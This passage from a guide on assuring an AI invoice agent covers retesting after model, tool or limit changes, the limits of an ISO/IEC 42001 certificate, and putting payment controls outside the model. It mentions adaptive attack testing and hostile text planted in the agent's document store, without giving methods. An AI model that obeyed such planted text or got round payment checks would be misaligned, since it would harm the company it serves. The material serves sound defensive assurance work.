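| A higher daily limit or fewer approvals | The worst-outcome calculation, the tests of the clerks, and the owner's acceptance |
| News of a successful attack on a similar product | That kind of attack |
| No known change | A short set of attacks every month, in case a supplier changed something without notice |

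Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive, and staff might respond by not reporting small changes. A short set of automated tests, including every attack that has worked on this agent, avoids most of the delay and expense. It cannot replace adaptive testing, because developers will gradually fix everything in the set while new attacks appear outside it.

### What a certificate leaves out

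Suppose the kitchen company received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January, and its agent passed a thorough adaptive test the same month. In March the supplier replaced the model. In May the company began accepting invoices through a web portal, and in June a plug-in update brought new tool descriptions. In September a manager doubled the daily limit to clear a backlog.

In October the company can truthfully tell a customer that it holds a valid certificate and that its agent passed an adaptive test. But the test covered a different model with different tools, and the tested system had never read anything from the portal. The maximum loss has risen to €400,000, but the finance director accepted only €200,000. The document store has also changed every day, and a list of software versions would not reveal a hostile text added last week.

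The certificate also covers only the management system, not the agent's resistance to attack. The auditors sampled the company's records and may never have looked at the invoice agent. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and for the statement that lists which controls the company applies. The certificate is still some evidence that the company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. A company that does so is more likely to notice in September that somebody has doubled the limit, though the certificate does not prove that anyone noticed.

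Some of January's evidence lasts longer than the rest. The attack success rate is out of date as soon as the model changes, but a tester can check in a few minutes whether the accounting system still blocks the agent from approving a payment. This is a practical reason to put the most important limits outside the model, where the company can show on any day that they still work.

The OCC describes assurance as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. An auditor can check this by picking a past date at random and asking which model, prompt, tools, permissions and daily limit the agent had that day, and when someone last tested that combination. A company that can't answer doesn't know which of its test results still apply.
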